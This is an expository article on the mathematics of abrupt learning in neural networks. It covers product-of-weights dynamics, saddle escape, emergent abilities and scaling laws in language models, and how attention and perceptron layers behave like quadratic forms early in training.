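# Why multiplicative and compositional structure makes gradient learning abrupt

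## Plateaus, sudden gains and smooth loss curves

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which brings the outputs a little closer to the desired ones. Although each change is small, networks often make almost no progress on a particular ability for thousands of steps and then acquire it in a short burst. According to one family of theories, this happens because the ability depends on several parts of the network at once, and training barely strengthens any one of them until the others are partly in place.

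### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the effect has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input *x* is either +1 or −1. The hidden unit multiplies it by a weight *a*, and the output unit multiplies the result by a second weight *b*, so the output is *abx*. Suppose the task is to reproduce the input. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that much larger networks split into independent copies of this two-weight system, provided they contain no nonlinear units and start from suitable weights.

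The *loss* measures how wrong the network is on average over its training examples. With half the squared error as the measure, the loss here is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

and it reaches zero when *ab* = 1. *Gradient descent* works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In the limit of infinitely small steps the jerky path becomes a smooth one, called *gradient flow*, and differential equations describe it:

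da/dt = b(1 − ab)  and  db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The factor (1 − *ab*) is the remaining error. The second factor is the other weight, so for a given error, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other.

Training usually begins from small random weights, whose typical size is called the *initialization scale*. If *a* = *b* = 0.01, the loss is 0.4999, hardly better than the 0.5 of a network that always outputs zero. The error is close to 1, but each weight moves at a speed of only about 0.01. When both weights reach 0.5, the error has shrunk to 0.75, but the speed has risen to 0.375, more than 37 times as high. A network with a single weight *w* and output *wx* starts at almost full speed and only slows down, because its equation is dw/dt = 1 − w. The two-weight network learns slowly, then fast, then slowly again as the error approaches zero (the exact solution is an S-shaped logistic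 curve).

A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which the loss barely changes. A *takeoff* is the short period in which an ability goes from nearly absent to nearly complete. The start and end of a plateau depend partly on convention. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2020) defines a plateau as the period when the logarithm of the loss falls at less than half its final rate. By that measure, smaller inputs produced longer plateaus at lower loss, which are easy to miss on an ordinary plot.

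A *feature* is a function of the input that the network computes internally and that later layers use. In the two-weight network, it is *ax*. A *skill* is a separable ability that lowers the loss on the examples that need it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) equates a skill with the ability to perform a task, and notes that other researchers use the terms tasks, quanta or abilities. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) made skills measurable by writing each one as a mathematical function and defining *skill strength* as the correlation between that function and the network's output. In the two-weight network, skill strength is *ab*.

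Real networks have many skills to learn, so the initialization scale also matters after the first plateau. In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that in a broad class of simplified models, smaller starting weights push the takeoffs of different skills further apart in time. If the weights start small enough, the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus.

### Three observations

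Staircases do appear in practice, at least when one measures a single ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden gains in Pythia, a public family of language models with weights saved at many points in training. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated count: after 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the next item should be 9. The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very small until some point in training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run.

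*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tested whether a jump in language models that learn by filling in missing words appeared only because training took larger steps at that moment, squeezing ordinary progress into fewer steps. It replotted the run against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the length of the path they had travelled. The jump appeared in all three plots.

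The second observation concerns finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper's best-known example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The language model GPT-3's score stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). For LaMDA, a Google model family, the rise came at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

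Researchers still cite the finding, with more reservations than in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls emergent abilities one of the most interesting phenomena of scaling but notes that their suddenness is disputed. The dispute goes back to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. That explains some cases, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews several others in which the jump remains under a smoother metric. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models of the same size from different random starts and found that the results clustered into successes and failures, with the share of successes rising gradually as models grew. This evidence suggests that a jump can be real for a given series of models without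 marking the smallest size at which the skill is possible.

Against both kinds of suddenness stands the third observation: the total loss of language models falls smoothly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions) and found that the loss follows a *power law*, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For model size *N*, with enough data and training, they fitted

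L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model is small or large. A thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 0.59. They found similar laws for the amount of data and of compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, and the loss *within* a run also followed a power law after an initial period.

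These laws still guide the training of large models, according to Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, although some details have changed. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute for larger models, but later work on the Chinchilla model favours increasing model size and data together, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. Researchers still debate why the laws hold. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, presented the first theory to predict the exponents for modern language models trained on real text, but it covers only the case in which data is the limiting resource.

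Abrupt gains in individual skills are compatible with a smooth overall loss curve. A skill that matters for one example in a thousand can improve almost instantly while barely changing the average loss, and many such improvements at different times could add up to a smooth curve.

### Two senses of emergence, and what a logarithmic axis does to them

The word "emergence" is used for patterns in two kinds of graph. In graphs of *emergence in training time*, the horizontal axis counts steps within one run, and all the points come from the same network at different steps. In graphs of *emergence with scale*, each point is a separate network, trained from its own random start, and the horizontal axis shows its size, data or compute. The equations for *a* and *b* apply directly to the first kind. They apply to the second only with a further assumption, such as that larger models reach their takeoffs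 sooner, so more takeoffs happen before training stops.

The Pythia experiments give that assumption some support. Baherwani and colleagues studied ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned to continue the count. At 160 million and 410 million, all ten did, and the larger models learned it earlier on average. Someone who saw only the final result of one run per size might well have reported a threshold in scale.

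There is a more mundane reason for caution. Graphs of emergence with scale usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances stand for equal *multiples*. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) gives a simple example of what this can do. Suppose accuracy is exactly 25 + 0.3*X* percent, and let *X* be the number of parameters in billions:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
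|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 25.03 | 25.3 | 28 | 55 |

On a linear axis this is a straight line, since each additional billion parameters adds 0.3 points. On a logarithmic axis the four models are evenly spaced, but the gains between them are 0.27, 2.7 and 27 points, so the curve looks flat and then rises steeply even though the gain per parameter is constant.

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, answered this objection in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He redrew the arithmetic results on a linear axis and reported that the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. He also defended the logarithmic axis as the natural one because developers enlarge models by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for example, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

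Both sides are partly right, as published figures for three-digit addition show. Berti and colleagues quote accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. On a logarithmic axis, the rise is much steeper between the last two models than before. Per billion parameters, though, accuracy rose by less than 0.2 percentage points up to the first model, by 1 point between the first and second, and by only about 0.44 points between the second and third. The rate of improvement does increase somewhere around 6 to 13 billion parameters, but much of the apparent jump at the end comes from the logarithmic axis. Three models are too few to show what happens in between.

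The same thing can happen to training time. A takeoff from step 50,000 to step 100,000 fills half the width of an ordinary plot of 100,000 steps, but about 6% of a logarithmic plot that starts at step 1. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law appears as a straight line and small departures from it are easier to see, as *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) notes. This works cleanly only if the loss approaches zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss always remains. Barkeshli and colleagues found that ignoring this remainder can make the estimated exponent less than half its true value.

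### Components that help only jointly

The choice of axes does not explain all of the abruptness, since the two-weight network learns slowly at first and then quickly even when time is plotted on a linear scale. Each weight affects the output only when the other is nonzero, so if *b* is zero, the loss does not depend on *a* and gradient descent leaves *a* unchanged. If both weights are zero, neither ever changes. Small random starting weights allow learning to begin, and each weight's growth then speeds up the other's.

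A *component* of a skill is a part of a network that the skill needs together with other parts. It can be a weight, a feature or a larger mechanism. The central idea is that components that help only jointly give each other little or no learning signal at first. Once some of them begin to form, the signal to the rest grows and learning accelerates.

In the two-weight network, the dependence comes from multiplying the two weights. Any layered network has some of this structure, because a signal passes through the weights of one layer and then those of the next. Nam and colleagues describe the result as one layer's update speeding up the other's.

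The dependence can also lie in the data. Suppose two input bits are each +1 or −1 at random, and the right answer is their product, which is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. A feature that tracks only one of the bits has zero correlation with the answer, so a network has to find both bits before either improves its predictions. Sparse parity, a standard test problem in this field, is a harder version that hides a few such bits among many irrelevant ones.

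Finally, the components may be whole steps of a computation. The counting task in the Pythia models depends on two kinds of attention head, units that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. One kind links each item to the item just before it. The other can then use those links to find and copy what followed the earlier 8. Baherwani and colleagues found that the task requires both. When they took the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from just after the takeoff and imposed them on the model from just before it, the earlier model immediately gained most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the heads work jointly, but weaker evidence about how they were learned, because two heads could be useless without each other and still each receive some signal of its own during training. To test whether one head can develop only after the other,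 an experimenter has to fix one in its finished form from the start and measure how quickly the other develops.

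## How a product of weights produces a slow start and a rapid rise

The two-weight network has an exact solution, which gives the lengths of the plateau and the takeoff. To cover more than one task, its equations need three quantities that were 1 before. The target size *S* is the output the finished skill should produce. The frequency *p* is the share of training examples that need the skill (the rest give it no learning signal). The learning rate *r* scales every step of gradient descent. Time *t* counts these steps.

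### One weight against two

Suppose first that a single weight *a* carries the whole skill. The loss is ½p(S − a)², and gradient flow gives

da/dt = rp(S − a)

If *a* starts at zero, the solution is a = S(1 − e^(−rpt)). The error shrinks by the same fraction at every step, so there is no plateau.

For a product *ab*, with loss ½p(S − ab)², the two-weight equations become

da/dt = rpb(S − ab)  and  db/dt = rpa(S − ab)

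Write *R* for *ab*, the skill strength. By the product rule, dR/dt = rp(a² + b²)(S − R). Weights that start equal stay equal, since they then obey the same equation, and in that case a² + b² is just 2R. So

dR/dt = 2rpR(S − R)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards the limit of its food supply. Growth is proportional both to what is already there, *R*, and to what is still missing, *S* − *R*. The easiest way to solve it is to follow the ratio of the two, R/(S − R), which grows exponentially at the rate 2rpS. Rearranging gives

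R(t) = S / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1)e^(−2rpSt))

where R₀ is the strength at the start. (Nam and colleagues use the same formula for many skills at once, each with its own frequency.)

Take S = 1. The skill reaches half strength after ln(1/R₀ − 1)/(2rp) steps, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes ln(9)/(rp) steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a skill that one example in ten needs, *rp* is 0.001, and the milestones are as follows:

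| Steps until the skill reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, starting at 0 | 105 | 693 | 2,303 |
| Two weights, R₀ = 0.01 | 1,199 | 2,298 | 3,396 |
| Two weights, R₀ = 0.000001 | 5,809 | 6,908 | 8,006 |

Multiplication makes the rise look sudden by adding a wait before it, not by making the rise itself fast. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2,197 steps in every row, and the pair's top speed, which it reaches at half strength, is only half the single weight's starting speed. For R₀ = 0.01, the time to half strength is about 1.05 times the rise time, which gives a gentle S-shape. For R₀ = 0.000001, it is 3.1 times the rise time. Each tenfold cut in the starting weights lowers R₀ a hundredfold and adds about 2.3/(rp) steps to the wait, slightly more than one rise time.

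The skill grows throughout the wait. In the example, its strength takes about 4,600 steps to rise from 0.000001 to 0.01, a ten-thousandfold increase, yet the loss falls by only 2%. Early on, the strength grows by a steady percentage, but the loss depends on the strength's absolute size, which is still small.

Halving the frequency *p* doubles both the wait and the duration of the rise, so a rare skill has the same curve as a common one, stretched in time. Halving the target size *S* also doubles the duration of the rise, but only nearly doubles the wait. With a single weight, target size would not affect the timing, because a larger target also produces a proportionally larger error signal. In the product, a larger error makes both weights grow faster, and each one's growth then speeds up the other's.

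### From two weights to a whole linear network

The logistic solution comes from Saxe and colleagues, who wanted to explain why networks with several layers learn in stages. They studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear units, which multiplies the input by one weight matrix and then another. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns very differently.

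The analysis starts with the table of correlations between every input and every desired output. Singular value decomposition splits this table into independent *modes*. Each mode pairs one pattern across the inputs with one pattern across the outputs, and its strength corresponds to *S* in the two-weight equations. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode follows those equations on its own. The time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength (apart from a logarithmic term), so the network learns the strongest relationships in the data first.

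Random starting weights do not line up with the modes. The full equations then contain a cooperative part, in which the incoming and outgoing weights of one mode enlarge and align each other, and a competitive part, which pushes the weights of different modes apart and causes some delay. To test how much leaving out the competition affects the logistic solution's accuracy, Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each linked to 1,000 output features with a tree-like structure. The logistic curves fitted the linear network reasonably well. They also fitted a network with tanh units, which are nonlinear and S-shaped, although Saxe and colleagues warned that the tanh result probably depends on the task.

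### Three or more factors

A deeper network multiplies more weights together. Let *L* equal weights have the product R = a^L. Each weight now has *L* − 1 others as multipliers, so da/dt = rp·a^(L−1)(S − a^L), and the strength obeys

dR/dt = rpL·R^(2 − 2/L)(S − R)

This is the single-weight equation when L = 1 and the logistic equation when L = 2. While the skill is weak, two equal weights grow by a constant percentage per step, so cutting their starting size tenfold adds a fixed number of steps. With three weights (L = 3), the percentage growth is proportional to *a*, so smaller weights have further to go and also grow more slowly in percentage terms. Cutting their starting size tenfold therefore makes the wait about ten times as long.

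With S = 1, *rp* = 0.001 and three weights that start at 0.01, R₀ is again 0.000001. Early on, da/dt is almost exactly *rp*a², which gives 1/a = 100 − 0.001t. After 50,000 steps each weight has only doubled to 0.02, and the strength is 0.000008. After 90,000 steps the weights are near 0.1 and the strength is near 0.001, still too small to see on a loss curve. The skill reaches 10% at about step 97,960, half strength at 99,150 and 90% at 99,970. The wait to reach 10% is about 49 times as long as the rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 3.1 times for two weights with the same R₀.

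In general, the wait grows like ln(1/R₀) for two factors and like (1/R₀)^(1 − 2/L) for three or more. The effect of adding factors is easiest to see with the size of each starting weight held fixed. These are the times to half strength for S = 1, in units of 1/(rp):

| Number of factors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight starts at 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 50 | 333 |
| Each weight starts at 0.01 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 | 333,000 |

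Induction heads, which are attention heads that find and copy earlier items, are a real example of a skill with three interdependent parts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found three interacting subcircuits behind the sudden appearance of these heads.

Saxe and colleagues also found that very deep linear networks are only a finite amount slower than shallow ones. This is compatible with the table because the two differ in what stays fixed as layers are added. Saxe and colleagues fixed the *product* at the start. In their tests on handwritten digits, it was 0.001 for networks with up to 99 weight matrices, so each factor in the deepest networks began at about 0.93. (They also had to lower the learning rate in proportion to depth to keep training stable.) Learning times leveled off as depth increased, but the slowdown can still be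 large. For S = 1 and a starting product of 0.001, their formulas give a time to half strength at infinite depth of about 145 times the two-factor time.

The number of factors also affects how cleanly a network learns one skill before the next. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, worked out how small the starting weights must be for one skill to be nearly finished before another has visibly begun. With two factors they must be exponentially small, in a sense that depends on how close the two targets are, while with three or more, polynomially small is enough. Suppose two equally frequent skills have targets of 1 and 1.1, and the larger has to reach 90% before the smaller reaches 10%. By the equations above, the starting weights must be below about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for two-factor skills, but only below about 0.045 for three-factor skills. Gissin and colleagues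 conclude that shallow models can learn in separate phases but are unlikely to be seen doing so, whereas deeper models can do so at realistic starting sizes.

### Why the plateau ends

Because learning never starts from *a* = *b* = 0, one might picture this point as a trap, with a ridge around it that the network has to get over by luck. That picture is wrong. Near the origin the loss is approximately

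½pS² − pS·ab

and it falls if the weights move away from zero with the same sign, but rises if they move away with opposite signs. The surface has the shape of a mountain pass, and mathematicians call such a point a *saddle*.

Adding and subtracting the two weight equations shows what happens to a network that starts nearby:

d(a + b)/dt = rp(a + b)(S − ab)  and  d(a − b)/dt = −rp(a − b)(S − ab)

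Until the skill is learned, the sum of the weights moves away from zero and their difference shrinks. Only a network that starts with *a* exactly equal to −*b* converges to the origin, and random initialization has zero probability of producing such a network. (If the sum starts out negative, both weights end up negative, and their product reaches the same value.) Under gradient flow, the loss decreases throughout, and the weights escape the saddle without noise. The saddle delays learning by an amount that depends on how close to it training begins.

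A pair of small starting weights takes about as long to reach half strength as a balanced pair in which each weight equals the average of the two. Two weights of 0.01 take 4.6/(rp) steps. Weights of 0.01 and −0.009, whose average is 0.0005, take 7.6/(rp) steps because the difference between them must first shrink.

In larger networks, most of the starting weights may be useless in this way. Suppose the target is the product of two vectors (lists of numbers), each with 10,000 entries and length 1, and the network starts with two random vectors of length 1. Each will typically overlap with its target by only about 0.01, so nearly all the initial output is wrong, and the loss is about twice that of a network that outputs nothing. Training first shrinks the irrelevant parts. The loss therefore drops at once, levels off near the value for zero output while the small correct parts grow, and then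 drops again. A quick early improvement therefore doesn't rule out a product structure.

With three or more factors, the origin is a flatter saddle. If *p* and *S* are 1, moving both weights of a two-factor product from 0 to 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0001, but moving all three weights of a three-factor product by the same amount lowers it by only about 0.000001. With three or more factors, the loss has no downward curvature to second order in any direction at the origin. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) analysed both kinds of saddle without the special starting weights of Saxe and colleagues. They found that, for random weights of overall size α, the escape time grows like −ln α with two layers and like α^−(L−2) with L > 2 layers, which agrees with the calculation for equal factors.

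They also proved that, in the limit of very small starting weights, the network travels from the origin to a second saddle, where it has learned a single mode. This happens with certainty in networks of up to three layers, and with a probability of at least one half in deeper ones. They conjecture that training then continues from saddle to saddle, learning one more mode each time. Their simulations support this, but a network might approach the second saddle from an unlucky direction, and in deep networks the region around that saddle is harder to analyse than the region around the origin.

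### When the abruptness disappears

A product of weights does not always produce a plateau, and the simplest way to avoid one is to start with larger weights. For S = 1, two weights that start at 0.5 have an initial strength of 0.25 and reach half strength after 0.55/(rp) steps, sooner than a single weight starting from zero. If R₀ is at least half of S, the curve never speeds up.

In a wide network, whether the starting weights count as large depends on the width, because the outputs of many hidden units add up. Jacot and colleagues reduced the variance of the starting weights (their average squared size) as they made linear networks wider. If the variance shrinks more slowly than 1/width, a wide network begins close to a solution and far from any saddle, and the plateaus vanish. If it shrinks faster, the plateaus get longer with width. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/width, the plateaus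 remain and their length stays roughly constant.

A single large factor can be enough to remove the plateau. The two weight equations imply that

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2rpab(S − ab) − 2rpab(S − ab) = 0

so the difference between the squared weights, c = a² − b², keeps its starting value throughout training. This conserved difference makes it possible to drop the assumption that *a* and *b* are equal. Since (a² + b²)² = c² + 4R², the strength obeys

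dR/dt = rp√(c² + 4R²)(S − R)

If *c* is close to zero, this is the logistic equation again. If *c* is much larger than 2*S*, the square root barely changes, and the equation reduces to the single-weight equation with its rate multiplied by *c*. Differentiating once more shows that the curve can accelerate only if the size of *c* is below S/√2, or about 0.71*S*. For example, if S = 1 and the weights start at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the strength starts at zero, but *b*'s gradient is multiplied by *a*, which is already 1. The skill therefore begins to improve at the speed of a single weight and slows from there.

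The same holds for whole layers. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how the layer with large weights in a heavily unbalanced network gets almost no gradient and stays nearly fixed, while the layer with smaller weights learns. They call this mutual scaling of layers the dynamical feedback principle, and argue that researchers should find out how much of deep learning it explains before turning to nonlinear units. This is a research strategy, not a finding, but the arithmetic of the two-weight case does show how much layered structure can do alone.

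Starting weights that keep signals at a reasonable average size can still produce the delay. Saxe and colleagues found that learning time in deep linear networks increased with depth when the starting weights were independent Gaussians, scaled to preserve the average length of a signal, but not when the starting matrices were random orthogonal ones, which preserve the length of every signal. Multiplying many Gaussian matrices makes a few directions very large and shrinks most almost to nothing, so most modes still start with a tiny product even though the average signal length is preserved.

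Real networks have nonlinear units, which behave almost linearly when their inputs are small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, used this to extend the theory to deep networks with smooth units such as tanh. The conserved difference is no longer exactly constant in these networks, but it changes so little near the origin that the argument still holds until the first escape. Their main correction is that the number of layers that start small determines how the wait depends on the starting size, while the total number of layers affects only a constant factor. If *k* layers start at a small size ε and the others at ordinary size, the wait is roughly independent of ε for k = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) for k = 2 and grows like ε^−(k−2) for k ≥ 3. The wait in a ten-layer network with two small layers therefore depends on ε in the same way as the wait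 for a product of two weights.

Rawal and DeWeese checked the law on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each *k*, they set one constant using a single training condition, then predicted the escape times in the other conditions. The predictions closely matched the observed times. As in the linear case, the escape time was inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between inputs and target.

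Their analysis also shows that the staircase of modes in linear networks does not fully generalise to nonlinear ones. In a nonlinear network with a single output, the features that make up a target first emerge together, in proportions fixed in advance by the target and the data, rather than each having a separate first escape. The calculation assumes that the target has some correlation with the individual inputs. If that correlation is zero, the term that drives the weights away from the origin vanishes, and any escape has to come from weaker, higher-order effects on a different timescale.

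## Why ordinary network layers behave like products early in training

Rawal and DeWeese's deep networks are nonlinear, yet their waiting times follow the same laws as plain products of weights. Ziyin and colleagues offer a general explanation, which is that almost any kind of layer with small weights computes approximately a sum of products of two weights. This follows from a few facts about how layers are built.

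First, layers consist of interchangeable units. In a two-layer perceptron, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, passes it through a nonlinear function and sends the result to the output through another weight. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged. The same holds for the filters of a convolutional layer and the heads of an attention layer. Second, a unit whose own weights are all zero usually has zero gradient, whatever the other units' weights are. The theory also requires the output to be three times differentiable with respect to the weights.

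Now expand the output around the point where all weights are zero. Let *w*ᵢ be the list of weights belonging to unit *i*. The expansion starts with a constant, followed by terms with one weight, terms with two weights multiplied together, and so on. The zero-gradient condition removes the terms with one weight. It also removes products of weights from *different* units, because one unit's gradient stays at zero while the others change. Only products of two weights within the same unit remain, and since the units are interchangeable, these have the same coefficients in every unit. For an input *x*, the output is therefore

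f(W) ≈ f(0) + Σᵢ wᵢᵀA(x)wᵢ = f(0) + Tr[WWᵀA(x)]

where *W* is the matrix with the lists *w*ᵢ as its columns, and the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The error is of third order in the weights. Ziyin and colleagues call this expression the *neural quadratic form*. Everything specific to the type of layer is in the matrix A(x), which depends on neither the weights nor the number of units.

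### The two-layer perceptron

A perceptron with input weights *u*ᵢ, output weights *v*ᵢ and nonlinear function φ has the output Σᵢ vᵢφ(uᵢ·x). Suppose φ(0) = 0, as for tanh. Near zero, φ(z) is approximately φ′(0)z, so

f(W) ≈ φ′(0) Σᵢ vᵢ(uᵢ·x)

In matrix form, with a semicolon between the two rows of blocks,

A(x) = ½φ′(0) [0, x; xᵀ, 0]

Because of the zero blocks, no input weight multiplies another input weight and no output weight multiplies itself. The other blocks pair each input weight with the unit's output weight. With one input, one hidden unit and φ′(0) = 1, the result is *abx*, the two-weight network.

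The condition φ(0) = 0 excludes functions such as the logistic sigmoid, which equals ½ at zero. With a sigmoid, an output weight affects the result even when the input weights are zero, so the network can learn the average answer immediately, and only the part that depends on the input is delayed. Ziyin and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by adding terms with one weight. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, breaks the smoothness condition because it has a kink at zero. It still behaves like a product, in that shrinking a ReLU unit's input and output weights tenfold shrinks its output a hundredfold.

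Other layers multiply different pairs of weights. In a convolutional layer that sums its results over the whole image, filter weights multiply output weights. In a mixture of experts, which sends inputs to specialised subnetworks, routing weights multiply the experts' weights.

### Attention begins as averaging

An attention head takes a weighted average of a sequence of tokens, such as words. Its query and key weights determine how much each token counts, and its value and output weights transform the average. If the query and key weights start near zero, every token counts almost equally at first. The head then roughly multiplies the plain average of the tokens by a value weight and an output weight, which is again a product of two weights.

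The query and key weights affect the output only by shifting this average, and the shift must then pass through the value and output weights. Their effect therefore first appears in a product of four weights. If all weights are about 0.01, the gradient of a value weight contains one small factor and that of a query weight contains three, so the query weight changes about 10,000 times more slowly, ignoring constants.

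The expansion implies an order of learning. The value and output weights grow first, while the head only averages its inputs. Once the value and output weights have grown, the query and key weights form a product of two small weights, which causes a separate delay. The same kind of product appears in a simplified head that Ziyin and colleagues analysed separately, in which the value and output weights are fixed constants and the query and key weights enter at second order. Theorists often study such heads, which omit the first stage.

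All of this assumes that the average token carries some information about the answer. If it carries none, the value and output weights get no signal at second order, and all four kinds of weight have to grow together. In the earlier calculation with equal factors, four weights of 0.01 took about 1,000 times as long as two did.

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) supports the predicted order with an analysis of a small transformer, in which a two-layer perceptron follows attention. The perceptron makes the leading term a product of one value weight and two perceptron weights. In the first stage, these weights grow while the query and key weights barely move. The query and key weights change substantially only in the second stage, after the others have nearly settled. The theory assumes that the others settle, but experiments on artificial and real data, with one or more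 layers, showed both stages.

The order can also determine whether training succeeds. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained a one-head model to report whether a string contained a particular symbol. When they trained all the weights together, the output weights began to single out the symbol before attention did. They also proved that taking one step on the output weights, then one on attention, then training the output weights further can solve the task. If attention starts out uniform, taking a single attention step first and then training the output weights fails for at least one choice of symbol. This is easiest to understand when the output weights treat all symbols alike, because moving attention then doesn't change the output. Their model merges the query and key weights into one score per symbol, so attention acting through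 untrained output weights is enough to cause the delay, even without four separate factors.

### Competing modes

In the quadratic form, the weights affect the output only through the matrix M = WWᵀ, whose entries are products of two weights summed over all units. Ziyin and colleagues proved that two layers with different weights but the same M produce the same outputs throughout training if they see the same data in the same order. Extra width is therefore largely redundant at this stage. After some rescaling, *k* + 2 hidden units are enough to reproduce the training of a perceptron with *k* inputs and one output, however wide it is.

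The equations for M are still hard to solve in general. They become much simpler if all training examples share an *eigenbasis*, meaning that one choice of axes makes the matrix A(x) diagonal for every example. Each axis is then a mode. Its size *z*ₖ, the total squared weight along that axis, obeys

dzₖ/dt = zₖ(gₖ − Σⱼ Cₖⱼzⱼ)

The growth rate *g*ₖ measures how well the mode's contribution to the output matches the targets, and *C*ₖⱼ measures how much the contributions of modes *k* and *j* overlap. Ecologists call this the *Lotka–Volterra equation*, where *z*ₖ is the population of a species. A species grows in proportion to its population, and species that eat the same food slow each other's growth.

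If two modes have growth rates of 1 and 0.8, and each limits itself with strength 1, the first grows faster and settles near size 1. With an overlap of 0.5, the second mode's growth rate then drops from 0.8 to 0.3, so it takes longer to grow. With an overlap of 0.9, the rate drops to −0.1 and the second mode dies out, because the first already contributes most of what the second would. A negative overlap would make the second mode grow faster.

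Without overlap, each mode follows the logistic curve of the two-weight network. If it starts at size *z*₀, it takes off at about

tₖ ≈ (1/gₖ) ln(1/z₀)

Here *z*₀ is a squared weight, so weights of 0.01 correspond to a *z*₀ of about 0.0001. Ziyin and colleagues simulated five such modes with growth rates of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16, starting from *z*₀ = 0.00001. The theory, including the constants that the short formula leaves out, predicts takeoff midpoints at times 11.5, 21.6, 40.5, 75.5 and 140. The simulation matched these predictions, and the loss fell in five steps. Reducing *z*₀ to 10⁻¹⁰ would widen the gap between the first two takeoffs from about 10 to about 22 without lengthening either takeoff, so the plateau between them would be much clearer.

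### From a staircase to a power law in time

With many modes the steps can merge into a smooth curve. Rank the modes from fastest to slowest, and let *V*ₖ be the amount by which learning mode *k* lowers the loss. Suppose both quantities fall as power laws of rank:

Vₖ ∝ k^(−a₁)  and  gₖ ∝ k^(−a₂)

The exponent *a*₁ describes how quickly the modes become less important, and *a*₂ how quickly they become slower to learn. By time *t*, the network has learned roughly the modes whose growth rate exceeds ln(1/z₀)/t, and their number grows like t^(1/a₂). The remaining loss is the sum of *V*ₖ over all later modes. If *a*₁ is greater than 1, the sum over modes beyond rank *K* is proportional to K^(−(a₁ − 1)), so

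remaining loss ∝ t^(−(a₁ − 1)/a₂)

In a simulation with 1,000 modes, *a*₁ = 2 and *a*₂ = 0.8, the predicted exponent was 1.25, so ten times as much training should cut the remaining loss by a factor of about 18. The simulated loss fell at this rate until few modes were left to learn.

Ziyin and colleagues then tried a tanh network with 64 hidden units, each receiving a different cosine wave as input. They chose the waves' strengths and the target so that the theory predicted exponents of 1.33, 1 and 0.8 in three versions of the task. The measured exponents were close, but the loss fell slightly more steeply than predicted. According to the theory, this is because the starting weights are small but not infinitely small. Weaker modes end up smaller, so from the same starting size they have less far to grow than the short formula assumes.

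An ordinary tanh perceptron that received the raw input showed no power law on this task. The quadratic form suggests that this is because the raw input was a single number *x*. When its weights are near zero, the perceptron can then produce only a multiple of *x*, which gives it one useful mode instead of 64. Adding input dimensions does not solve the problem, because a perceptron's matrices A(x) share an eigenbasis only if all its input vectors are multiples of one another, which is almost never true of real data. A more general solution in the same work avoids this restriction and covers the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, but it also gives a perceptron with a single output only one mode. This fits Rawal and DeWeese's finding that the features of such a target first emerge together.

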